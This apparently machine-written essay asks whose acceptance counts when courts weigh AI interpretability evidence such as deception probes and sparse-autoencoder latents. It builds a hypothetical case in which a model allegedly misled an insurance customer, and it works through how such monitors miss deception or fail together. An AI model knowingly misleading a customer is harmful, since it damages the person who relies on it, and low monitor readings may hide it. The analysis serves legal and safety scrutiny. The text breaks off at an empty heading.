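# Whose Acceptance Counts: The Relevant Scientific Community for AI Interpretability Methods

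## The general acceptance test and the interpretability methods it would judge

General acceptance is a test that some American courts use to decide whether a jury may hear evidence based on a scientific method. The side offering the evidence (the proponent) must show that the relevant experts widely agree that the method is reliable, though they need not be unanimous. Before looking for agreement, the judge must decide which experts count. Lawyers call this group the relevant scientific community.

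Interpretability researchers study the numbers that an AI model computes on its way to an answer, and sometimes change those numbers to see what effect that has. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. If a party offers the results of such a method in court, the judge may have to decide whose opinion of the method counts. The relevant community could be interpretability researchers themselves, machine learning researchers in general, every field that the claim draws on, or experts with no stake in the method. Judges and scholars of expertise developed versions of these four answers for other sciences. Applying them to interpretability is an extrapolation, and no rule of evidence specifies how to do it.

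### From *Frye* to *Daubert*

The general acceptance test originated in a dispute over a lie detector. A jury in the District of Columbia had convicted James Frye of second-degree murder. At trial, his lawyers had offered the testimony of William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who had examined Frye with a "systolic blood pressure deception test", a crude forerunner of the polygraph that Marston had devised. The trial judge refused to let him testify and also turned down an offer to repeat the test in front of the jury.

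The theory behind the test was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort that shows in a person's blood pressure. A liar's pressure should rise as the questions get closer to the sensitive points. A truthful person's pressure should start high because of nervousness about the examination, then gradually fall.

In *Frye v. United States*, the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude testimony about a deception test. Writing for the court, Van Orsdel (1923) acknowledged that it is hard to say when a discovery passes from the experimental stage to the demonstrable one, but he required the principle behind it to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The deception test did not yet have that acceptance among "physiological and psychological authorities".

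He did not explain why he chose those two fields. Presumably he chose them because the claim depended on both, with psychology covering the step from lying to nervous impulses and physiology covering the step from nervous impulses to blood pressure. He did not ask what deception testers thought of deception tests. There were very few such testers in 1923, and the witness was one of them.

The general acceptance test was the dominant American rule for novel scientific evidence for seventy years. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that it no longer governed in federal courts. Two children with serious birth defects, and their parents, had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers took during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies found that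 the drug causes malformations. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, similarities between the drug's chemical structure and those of substances known to cause birth defects, and reanalyses of the published human data.

The lower courts excluded all of it. The trial court held that, because so much epidemiology (the statistical study of disease in human populations) was available, an opinion on causation had to rest on it. The appeals court rejected the new analyses because they were unpublished, had not been peer-reviewed, and were produced for the lawsuit.

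Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, sent the case back. The Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*, he held, and nothing in Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, mentions general acceptance. A federal judge must instead check that the testimony is relevant and reliable. Blackmun listed considerations that usually bear on this, now known as the *Daubert* factors, and warned that they were no definitive checklist:

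- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential rate of error, and the existence of standards for running the technique
- general acceptance

On the last of these, a federal judge may name a relevant scientific community and assess how far it accepts the method, but does not have to. A judge in a *Frye* court must decide whose acceptance counts.

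Two other parts of the opinion are important for interpretability. The first is what Blackmun called "fit", the idea that a method can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. In his example, knowing the phase of the moon can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but without some further link, a full moon does not help it decide whether someone behaved irrationally. The second is a footnote about the word "reliable". Scientists call a method reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it supports what it purports to show. Courts use "reliable" to mean trustworthy in general, which for scientific evidence depends on validity. A deception detector that gives consistent scores is reliable in the scientists' sense, but it may still be measuring something other than deception.

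Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* no longer governed in the federal courts, but he doubted that judges could do what the majority now wanted of them. He did not think the rule gave them the obligation or the authority to become "amateur scientists". This concern is the main argument for the older test, because a judge who cannot assess a neural network can still find out what the people who can assess it think. The drawbacks are that sound new methods have to wait and that a field may accept a bad method it has grown comfortable with. Blackmun acknowledged that his own approach shared the first drawback, since any screening by judges will sometimes keep real insights from a jury.

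### Who has to prove what

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the text has also said that the proponent must show the court that each of these four conditions is more likely than not satisfied. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule was changed because many courts and litigants had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, which meant admitting the testimony and leaving the jury to decide how much it was worth. The Supreme Court had already applied the more-likely-than-not standard to preliminary questions of admissibility in 1987.

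State courts follow their own rules, and many have moved to *Daubert* or a similar standard. But as of 2025, California, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Washington still used general acceptance in some form, so the older test governs a large share of American trials.

The proponent bears the burden under either test. To show acceptance, proponents usually call witnesses from the field, point to the published literature, and cite earlier rulings that admitted the method. In *Daubert*, the lower courts had relied almost entirely on publication and on other courts' decisions.

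None of these is easy to apply to interpretability. The field is young and small, and many of the people who could testify work for the companies whose models they study. Much of the literature is preprints and company web pages, which have not been peer reviewed. The value of an earlier ruling also depends on how thoroughly the first judge examined the question.

### What the methods do

**Activations** are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Given "The capital of France is", a model might produce 4,000 numbers for each token at each layer. Nobody can read these numbers directly, and the methods below extract information from them or test what they do.

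A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property. They collect labelled examples, say 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, save the activations from one layer, and fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. In a toy model with three activations of 2, 0 and −1, weights of 0.5, 1 and −1, and a constant of −1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. A standard formula converts that sum into a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.73. The probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, so if the deceptive answers in the training set were also longer, it may partly detect length.

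Researchers train a **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of a great many, for instance 60 out of 65,000. The training rewards rebuilding the original activations accurately and using few latents. The latents are labelled afterwards. Suppose one is active on "the invoice was forged", "she faked her references" and "a counterfeit watch". A person, or more often another language model, looks at these passages and labels the latent "deception". The label describes the passages fairly, but they are all *about* deception, so they don't show whether the latent is also active when the model itself deceives somebody.

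Probes and SAEs only read a model's activations, while **activation patching** changes them to test whether they affect the output. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations at one spot. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in" and paste the saved activations into the same spot. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activations at that spot carry location information that the model uses.

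**Steering** also changes activations, but to push behaviour in a chosen way. Researchers might take the average difference between a model's activations on polite and on rude text, and add it to the activations while the model writes a reply. If the reply becomes more polite, the added difference has some causal connection with politeness, though it may well have other effects too.

### A developer in the dock

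In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses a developer's model to answer questions on its website. A customer asks whether a home policy covers flood damage, and the model answers yes. The policy excludes flood damage, and its text was in the model's input. The customer buys the policy, and a river later floods the ground floor of the home. The customer sues the developer, alleging that it released a model that knowingly misled a customer.

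In its defence, the developer offers two readings from the recorded conversation. A deception probe's score never rose above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the value of an SAE latent labelled "deception" was zero on every token.

This is quite close to what Frye's lawyers tried. The party under accusation produces a measurement taken while the words came out, and argues from it that there was no lie. To get from the readings to that conclusion, a judge or jury would have to accept several things:

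- The probe and the latent track deception, and not something that merely went along with deception in the examples.
- They work on conversations about insurance as well as on the researchers' own test material.
- A low reading means that deception was absent, and not that the instrument missed it.
- Whatever the instruments track has enough to do with what people mean by "knowingly".

The *Daubert* factor on error rates would become important at the third step. Developers who want to catch bad behaviour tend to care about false alarms, because a monitor that goes off constantly is useless. This developer is citing the lack of an alarm as evidence of honesty, so the relevant error rate is how often the probe misses deception. Suppose it flags 70% of deceptive answers and only 1% of honest ones. Someone who began at even odds that the model was being deceptive would still put the chance at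 about 23% after a low reading (0.5 × 0.30, divided by the sum of 0.5 × 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.99). The inactive latent would lower the figure further, but probably by less than a second independent test would. If both instruments read the same activations, they can easily fail together.

The customer's lawyers could also point out that both readings were taken without intervening in the model's computation. The developer has not shown that adding the probe's direction makes this model mislead people, or that removing it makes the model honest.

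### The gap that proposed Rule 707 would fill

In federal court, Rule 702 covers the two readings if an expert relies on them. It is less clear what happens if the developer has an engineer present them who exported the log but knows nothing about how the probe works. Furman's committee has been working on this gap for three years. One of Furman's examples is a facial recognition match presented by a witness who only "pressed the button".

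The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would hold "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to the standards of Rule 702. The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025 and led to two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and commentators disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert to vouch for it.

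The rule is not in force. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to recommend it for now, redrafted it, and planned to have specialists in AI and law examine the new version at its fall meeting. In September, the federal judiciary's rules report, from U.S. Courts (2026), still listed the rule as under "continued consideration". Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years from taking effect. Unofficial accounts are more pessimistic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), wrote that the proposal did not survive public comment, which goes further than the official reports. Bellin would fill the gap by extending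 the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, so that it also covers repeating an AI system's output.

The redraft still shows what the committee thinks a judge should look at. It would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, except in unusual cases. Its definition of artificial intelligence covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for human-defined objectives, which would seem to include a deception probe. The accompanying note directs judges to ask whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side has access to the system. The note does not list general acceptance. If nobody can explain how the process reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent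 has not shown it to be reliable, though validation studies with a low error rate can be enough to show reliability.

Accounts differ on how urgent the gap is. In written testimony included in the U.S. Courts (2026) packet for a January hearing, one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, since AI evidence includes non-generative tools such as facial recognition, but neither account concerns readings from inside a model.

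### Why the choice of community can decide the case

Suppose the flood case comes before a *Frye* court, and that most interpretability researchers consider deception probes reliable while most psychologists who study lying think the word "deception" is too strong. With the same probe, conversation and score of 0.1, the jury hears about the probe if the judge takes interpretability research as the relevant field, but not if the judge follows *Frye* itself and asks for authorities on each part of the claim. Something like this happened in *State v. Nieves*, a New Jersey case on shaken baby syndrome, where doctors accepted the diagnosis and biomechanical experts did not.

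The choice of community matters even more because the proponent bears the burden of proving actual acceptance, and experts who have never looked at the method do not help. Widening the community from a few hundred specialists to all of machine learning could get the evidence excluded even if nobody criticized the method, because most of the added people would have no opinion. Narrowing it risks admitting evidence too easily, since the smallest possible community is the people who built the probe. Even a narrow community may not agree. In the 2025 dispute over sparse autoencoders, specialists disagreed about what the method was good for.

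The same question is useful outside court. Developers sometimes publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, and these can include interpretability readings as evidence. A regulator or outside auditor who reads that a deception probe's readings stayed low during testing can ask who accepts the probe as a measure of deception, and for what use. No rule of evidence applies there and no judge has to rule yes or no by a deadline, so the answer can be a matter of degree, but the regulator or auditor still has to decide whom to ask.

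## The view that interpretability researchers should decide

The people who build and study deception probes and sparse autoencoders are the obvious ones to ask about them. They know which training examples cause problems, which settings change the result and how a reading can be wrong. A judge applying the general acceptance test relies on others to evaluate the method, and it would be odd to rely on people who know only a little more about it than the judge does.

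### Courts that deferred to specialists

Courts have defended the test itself on these grounds. Judge McGowan wrote in *United States v. Addison* (1974) that requiring general acceptance gives the "determinative voice" to those most qualified to assess a method. His court, the D.C. Circuit, had decided *Frye* about fifty years earlier. A California appeals court kept the test for much the same reason in *People v. Reilly* (1987).

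McGowan also had a practical reason. A generally accepted technique will have at least a small reserve of experts who can check how somebody applied it in a particular case. Jurors may think scientific evidence is infallible, so the other side needs a witness who knows the technique equally well. In the flood case, the customer's lawyers would want somebody who has seen deception probes fail and can explain how this one might have failed.

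The facts of *Addison* show whom McGowan had in mind. An anonymous caller reported a policeman in trouble, and two men shot a sergeant who went to help. A police technician compared voiceprints (pictures of the sound of a voice) and concluded that one of the defendants had made the call. The trial judge let the technician testify. The appeals court ruled that this was an error, but a harmless one because the sergeant recognized both men, having arrested them eleven days earlier.

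McGowan paid little attention to the views of voiceprint technicians and relied on two professors who studied speech. Peter Ladefoged, once a prominent opponent of the technique, had softened after a large new study but still thought that nobody knew the error rate for the general population. Donald Stuart thought it "dangerous and irresponsible" to claim an absolute identification. McGowan concluded that the scientific community "as a whole" had not accepted the technique. The determinative voice therefore belonged to researchers who had examined the evidence closely, including critics of the technique. For interpretability, the equivalent would be people who have tested probes and SAEs, whatever they concluded, and not the engineers who maintain a company's monitor.

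*Addison* still leaves open how many informed people a judge must hear from. The court in *People v. Williams* (1958) was satisfied with very few. Police in Oakland, California, had arrested two men for using narcotics, and a jail doctor gave them the Nalline test. The doctor measured each man's pupils, injected the drug Nalline, and measured them again at least half an hour later. In the doctor's experiments on about 2,300 people, non-users' pupils shrank, moderate users' stayed about the same, and heavy users' widened, as both defendants' did.

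Three doctors testified that their profession accepted the test. On cross-examination, they conceded that most of the profession had never come across it and that only the few specialists who dealt with narcotics accepted it. The court wrote that "in this age of specialization more should not be required" and decided that the specialists' acceptance was enough, because they were the people one would expect to know the test.

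*Williams* is the most helpful precedent for those who want interpretability researchers to decide, since many people in machine learning have never trained an SAE, but it is fairly weak. The defendants called no experts, so the court heard no criticism, and the main witness had run both the experiments and the tests in the case. The court also noted that the state legislature had recently authorized such tests for people on probation. *Out of the Daubert Fire and into the Fryeing Pan* (Cole, 2008) points out that the wider profession in *Williams* was merely ignorant of the test. The case therefore doesn't support letting specialists overrule outsiders who have examined a method and rejected it.

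The law professor Paul Giannelli surveyed the first half-century of this case law in *The Admissibility of Novel Scientific Evidence* (Giannelli, 1980). He concluded that there were "several Frye tests, not one", according to *The Admissibility of Novel Scientific Evidence in New York State* (Burke, 1995). Some courts applied the rule strictly, as in *Addison*, and some limited the field to people familiar with the technique, as in *Williams*. In *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (1975), a Massachusetts court took a middle course by listening to experts who knew only the theory of voiceprints but giving more weight to those with direct experience.

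Weighting opinions by experience is a good middle course because it lets a judge hear from outsiders without counting their unfamiliarity as rejection. *How Long Do We Keep Fryeing* (Polizzi, 2017) reports that defining the field too broadly or too narrowly has also caused trouble in California's courts.

According to Cole, every court that defined the relevant community narrowly in the voiceprint cases admitted voiceprints, and every court that defined it broadly and used no other test excluded them. None of the courts that chose the narrow definition defended it as a principle. The legal argument for specialists therefore supports having a general acceptance test more strongly than it supports defining the community narrowly.

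### Why doing the work might matter

Sociologists of science have a better argument for the tight boundary. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, ask whose opinion should count while a scientific question is still open. They start with the **core set**, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute. This set is often tiny, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups. They think only the core set can legitimately settle an esoteric question, such as whether a detector has picked up gravitational waves.

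This depends on a distinction between two kinds of expertise. People with **contributory expertise** can do the work themselves. People with **interactional expertise** understand a field well enough to discuss and criticize it, as an art critic does, without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans suggest that critics may be the best judges of art, because artists make art for an audience to experience. Science is less obviously made for an audience, so the people who do it have a stronger claim to judge it. Collins and Evans give scientists from other fields no more standing than any other citizens.

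They also give a reason to doubt that specialists are the easiest to convince. Members of a core set hear every counterargument from their rivals and remember how messy the experiments were, so they are slow to become certain. Scientists just outside the core set learn about the work from journals, colleagues and the press, which simplify it. Outsiders also tend to need a yes or no, for instance on whether to fund something, and once they have acted on an answer, they find it harder to keep doubting it. The sociologists call this "distance lends enchantment".

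If that holds for interpretability, a machine learning researcher who has read one impressive blog post about a "deception" latent might trust the latent more than someone who has spent a year training SAEs. Asking only specialists would then make the developer's evidence harder to admit. The opposite happened with voiceprints, where the practitioners were the ones who believed in the method. This may be because a core set forms around a dispute and so includes both sides, while the members of a profession all provide the same service.

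Collins and Evans limit the argument to esoteric questions and say that it does not carry over to science that directly affects the public. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticized them for starting from core sets. Whether a latent is active on a certain kind of text is a highly esoteric question, but whether a company's model knowingly misled a customer is not, even if the answer depends partly on the latent. The sociologists also warn that the two sides of a dispute often try to define each other out of the core set, and interpretability researchers have plenty of grounds for doing so.

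### Who the specialists are

No licence, exam or register determines who is an interpretability researcher. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with almost 30 authors from almost 20 organizations, gives a rough picture of the field. Nine authors listed a university affiliation, including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. Five were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which develop large models, though one of them had done the work before joining. Most of the rest were at smaller organizations, such as the AI safety group Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Apollo coordinated the review and supplied six of the authors, so the list probably leans towards researchers who care most about safety.

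A judge who looked only for professors, or only for papers in established journals, would miss much of this community. For example, a researcher at a government institute and an independent researcher made one of the more careful attempts to define the field, and they published it at a conference on AI ethics. Collins and Evans would not exclude such researchers, because they count people with specialist experience as experts whether or not they have certificates.

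The word "mechanistic" doesn't settle who belongs either. Sharkey and colleagues use it for work on the mechanisms by which networks generalize to inputs they have never seen. They contrast this with building models simple enough to read and with explaining why a model made a particular decision. But they acknowledge that people use the term inconsistently, and they cite Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who examined its meanings in 2024, for the point that it caught on partly for cultural reasons. In its cultural sense, the term refers to a social group, so two people can run the same experiment even though only one of them belongs to the group.

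*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter view, in which the field produces explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to structures that are really in it, trace how one step leads to the next, and be open to refutation.

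They also want an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps, not only its answers. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, shows the difference. A person might do it by carrying digits, but researchers found that one small model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. An explanation based on carrying digits could predict all of this model's answers correctly and still be wrong about how the model computes them.

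Suppose that three people offer to testify about the developer's probe:

- An engineer at an AI company who trains deception probes and goes to mechanistic interpretability workshops, but has never tested what happens when the activations change.
- A researcher who uses activation patching to trace how models recall facts, and has never trained a probe.
- A linguist who has trained probes to detect grammar for ten years and has never called the work mechanistic.

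The broad technical definition in Sharkey and colleagues could include all three, since they count probes among the field's tools when the probes are used to look for information that generalizes across many inputs. The cultural definition includes the engineer but not the linguist. The patching researcher fits the strict definition best, and the other two are doubtful cases because a probe alone doesn't trace causes.

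A court that used the strict definition could exclude the two witnesses who know most about how probes fail. That would make it a strange choice for a court, though it may be a good one for philosophy. A judge who wanted specialists would do better to ignore the word "mechanistic" and ask who has trained, tested or tried to break the kind of instrument in question. The probe and the latent would then have separate communities, with many of the same people in both.

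### What the specialists accept

Sharkey and colleagues combined their perspectives in the review without holding a vote, and they warn that it does not necessarily reflect the views of any one of them. The review is also from 2025, which is a while ago in this field. Even so, it is useful evidence of what a broad group of specialists were willing to publish under their names.

The review treats some claims as settled. Models often solve problems in ways that people would not. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a network's obvious parts (its neurons, attention heads and layers) are not the right units for explaining it. And to explain how any network works, researchers must divide it into components, describe what each component does, and test whether the description is correct.

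Whether current tools can carry out those steps is much less settled. According to the review's headings, methods for dividing up networks "lack solid theoretical foundations", probes detect correlations instead of the variables that cause a model's behaviour, and probes need carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts. The review lists monitoring a model for unsafe cognition, which is close to what the developer in the flood case says it did, as a goal that needs more progress.

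A probe can be informative and still leave the causal question open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, and the first is that the activations carry enough information about it. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of a set of answers are deceptive, there is one bit of uncertainty about each answer, as with a coin toss. The probe imagined earlier, which detects 70% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, removes about 0.46 of that bit. This is a substantial amount, so the activations carry at least that much information about deception in the test set. But the model may not use this information, and the figure could be much lower on conversations about insurance.

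### The astrologer objection

People who practise a technique nearly always accept it. Critics of *Frye* have long complained that if practitioners are the relevant community, astrologers can testify about astrology. Cole replies that courts instead look for acceptance among scientists beyond the technique's operators. In *Contreras v. State* (1986), a case about hypnosis, the Alaska Supreme Court counted the academic and medical professions that had studied or used hypnosis, but excluded people who were only technicians, because *Frye* requires scientific judgments as well as technical ones.

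That answer defends the general acceptance test, but it only partly supports letting specialists decide. In *Reed v. State* (1978), Maryland's highest court refused to limit the field to people who had experimented with voiceprints. It reasoned that scientists in related fields could be competent to judge other people's experiments, and that a court should not ignore their informed opposition. In the sociologists' terms, the court gave weight to interactional expertise.

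Defenders of the specialists can reply that interpretability differs from astrology in ways a judge can check. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can measure everything inside a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and change any part of the computation to see what happens. Astrologers can't move the planets to test their claims. The specialists also say publicly that their methods lack foundations, so they are not approving them automatically, although this doesn't show how often they catch their own errors.

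These points help, but not equally. Perfect repeatability shows only that a measurement is consistent, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement if the developer keeps the model's weights private. The published doubts are better evidence, because they show that a specialist can reject a method and remain a specialist. Similarly, a Massachusetts court said in *Canavan's Case* (2000) that the community must be broad enough for disagreement to be possible.

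The objection is still partly right, because interpretability researchers are likely to be more optimistic about the field than equally capable people who looked at it and chose to do something else, quite apart from any financial or career stake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the whole field rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Somebody who thinks this is false has little reason to spend years in the field. The resulting optimism matters most for broad claims about what interpretability can achieve, and less for questions such as whether a particular probe misses deception, on which optimists can and do disagree.

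### The verdict on the flood case

Before counting opinions, a judge has to identify the claim that specialists must accept. Cole describes how prosecutors defending fingerprint evidence devoted much of their effort to showing that everyone's skin is unique. Fingerprint matching relies on that premise, but someone can accept it and still doubt that examiners can match a smudged print correctly. The developer might similarly show that specialists accept that activations contain readable information, but it would need them to accept that its instruments can show that deception was absent.

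Specialists would probably agree that linear probes are a legitimate way to find out what information activations carry. The 2025 review suggests they would not agree that a score below 0.1 in a conversation about flood insurance shows that the model was honest. The developer has the burden of proof, so the judge should exclude the probe as evidence of honesty unless the developer can show that specialists have since accepted probes for this use. The judge might still admit the narrower statement that the activations did not resemble those from the deceptive training examples, but that would do little to help the developer's defence.

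The judge should exclude the latent's reading too, and with more confidence. The developer at least trained its probe on examples of deception. For the latent, it would need specialists to accept both the way the SAE divided up the activations and the label. The specialists' own review describes the foundations for dividing activations this way as weak, and the label is a hypothesis that still needs testing. A value of zero is especially hard to interpret, because any deception by the model could show up in other latents or in whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The developer could strengthen its case by testing the latent on conversations in which the model is known to have deceived someone. Specialists could then judge the latent by its error rate, as they would a probe, and the label would hardly matter.

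## The view that the wider machine learning field should decide

A judge who suspects that interpretability researchers are too hopeful about their own field could consult machine learning researchers more broadly. Most of them have never trained a sparse autoencoder, but their job involves comparing methods, and few would lose anything if deception probes turned out not to work. The voiceprint rulings in *Addison* and *Reed* offer some support for consulting them, since both courts looked beyond the people who used the technique.

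The best argument for letting the wider field decide is that its researchers know the alternatives. An interpretability researcher may ask whether the developer's probe picks up something real in the activations. A machine learning researcher will also ask whether the probe does better than a **baseline**, a simpler or established method. In the flood case, an obvious baseline is a second language model that reads the policy and the conversation and classifies the answer as deceptive or not. If this model catches as many deceptive answers as the probe does, the developer has little reason to rely on activations. If the two disagree, the judge needs to know which is right more often.

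### Saliency maps and random weights

In the late 2010s, researchers applied general-purpose checks like this to two popular ways of explaining a model's output. One was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that seem to matter to the answer. The simplest kind uses gradients to work out how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's score for, say, "bird". By 2018 researchers had developed many refinements, and they often favoured the ones whose pictures looked right.

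Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that did not rely on judging the maps by eye. In the first, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt", and trained a new model until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what a model has learned should change substantially in both tests. The models ranged from Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, to small networks that recognized handwritten digits.

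Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which throws away negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their product with the gradient is zero whatever the weights are, and the map keeps the digit's shape. The signs of the map's values changed almost as soon as the weights began to be randomized, but someone glancing at the map would still see a digit and might mistake it for an explanation.

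People can understand these results without having built a saliency method. The idea of shuffling labels came from outside explanation research. Moritz Hardt, one of the team, had earlier co-written a study that used shuffled labels to investigate how neural networks generalize.

Adebayo and colleagues were right not to present their results as a verdict on existing methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use both the test and saliency maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies the test to a new kind of image classifier. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods and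 found that 24 had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps.

One problem for the broad view is that some of the methods that later failed were in wide use before 2018. A judge who counted users across machine learning at that time could have concluded that the field accepted them.

### The dispute over attention

The other method was attention. In the text-processing networks of the time, an attention layer gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the model based its answer on the weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as an explanation of the model's answer.

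Wallace had presented attention as a source of interpretability a few years before he and Jain tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), on tasks such as rating film reviews and spotting diabetes in hospital notes. Their first test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on how much the output changed when the word was deleted. For recurrent networks, which read a text in order, the average correlation was below 0.5 on every dataset (1 would mean identical rankings).

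Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one hostile film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste". They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that produced the same score of 0.01, which meant "negative". They argued that if such different weights produce the same prediction, neither set explains why the model made it. But for patients who did have diabetes, for example, changing the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

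Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the second experiment. The parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could provide *an* explanation, even if not the only one.

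They proposed four tests of their own:

- They forced the weights to be equal. On a news-sorting task, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task could not settle the argument. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway.
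- They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the original model's weights, which suggests that the weights carried real information about which words mattered.
- They trained whole models to give the same answers with different weights. This worked, but the weights were usually harder to move than Jain and Wallace's experiment had implied. On three of the four datasets, they were also poor guides for the simpler network.

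Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should make anyone looking for the one true account of a model's decision more cautious. They concluded that whether attention explains anything depends on whether the reader wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which matches what the model did.

Researchers continued to use attention as an explanation, with modifications. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the critique led some researchers to design attention mechanisms meant to be more faithful, while others asked why attention was needed for explanation when saliency methods already existed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to show which sentences of a case led a model to predict a particular statute. It cites both sides of the dispute, then removes the highest-weighted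 sentences to check whether the prediction changes.

These episodes support using the wider field's tools more strongly than they support relying on its judgment. Baselines, repeated training runs and randomization are standard practice in machine learning, and they exposed problems that years of use had not. But several of the people who applied them already worked on explanation, and a poll of the rest of the field might not have revealed any problems.

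### Whether the field shares a standard

General acceptance also requires people to accept the same claim. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton considered whether researchers shared an unwritten definition and concluded that the term was ill-defined. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, finding causes and checking for unfairness. They also meant different things by it. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation, because each part had an intuitive meaning, or because the training procedure came with guarantees. A post-hoc explanation, such as a saliency map, might be useful without showing how the model works.

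The developer's two readings fall on different sides of that division. Labelling a latent "deception" suggests that part of the model's computation has an intuitive meaning, whereas a probe score can be useful without that claim. A researcher could accept one reading and reject the other, so a judge would learn little from hearing that the field "accepts interpretability".

Ten years later, the field still has no common standard. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify the claims in 617 papers on explanation from the three main machine learning conferences. Only 11% of the papers claimed to define interpretability or explainability mathematically. More than half claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, but the available tests measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another.

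This is less of a problem for the probe, because a probe is a classifier and machine learning has shared rules for testing classifiers. Researchers test them on examples held back from training, count false positives and false negatives, and often run an **out-of-distribution test**, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. The rules are much the same whether the classifier's input is pixels, words or activations.

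### What surveys have asked

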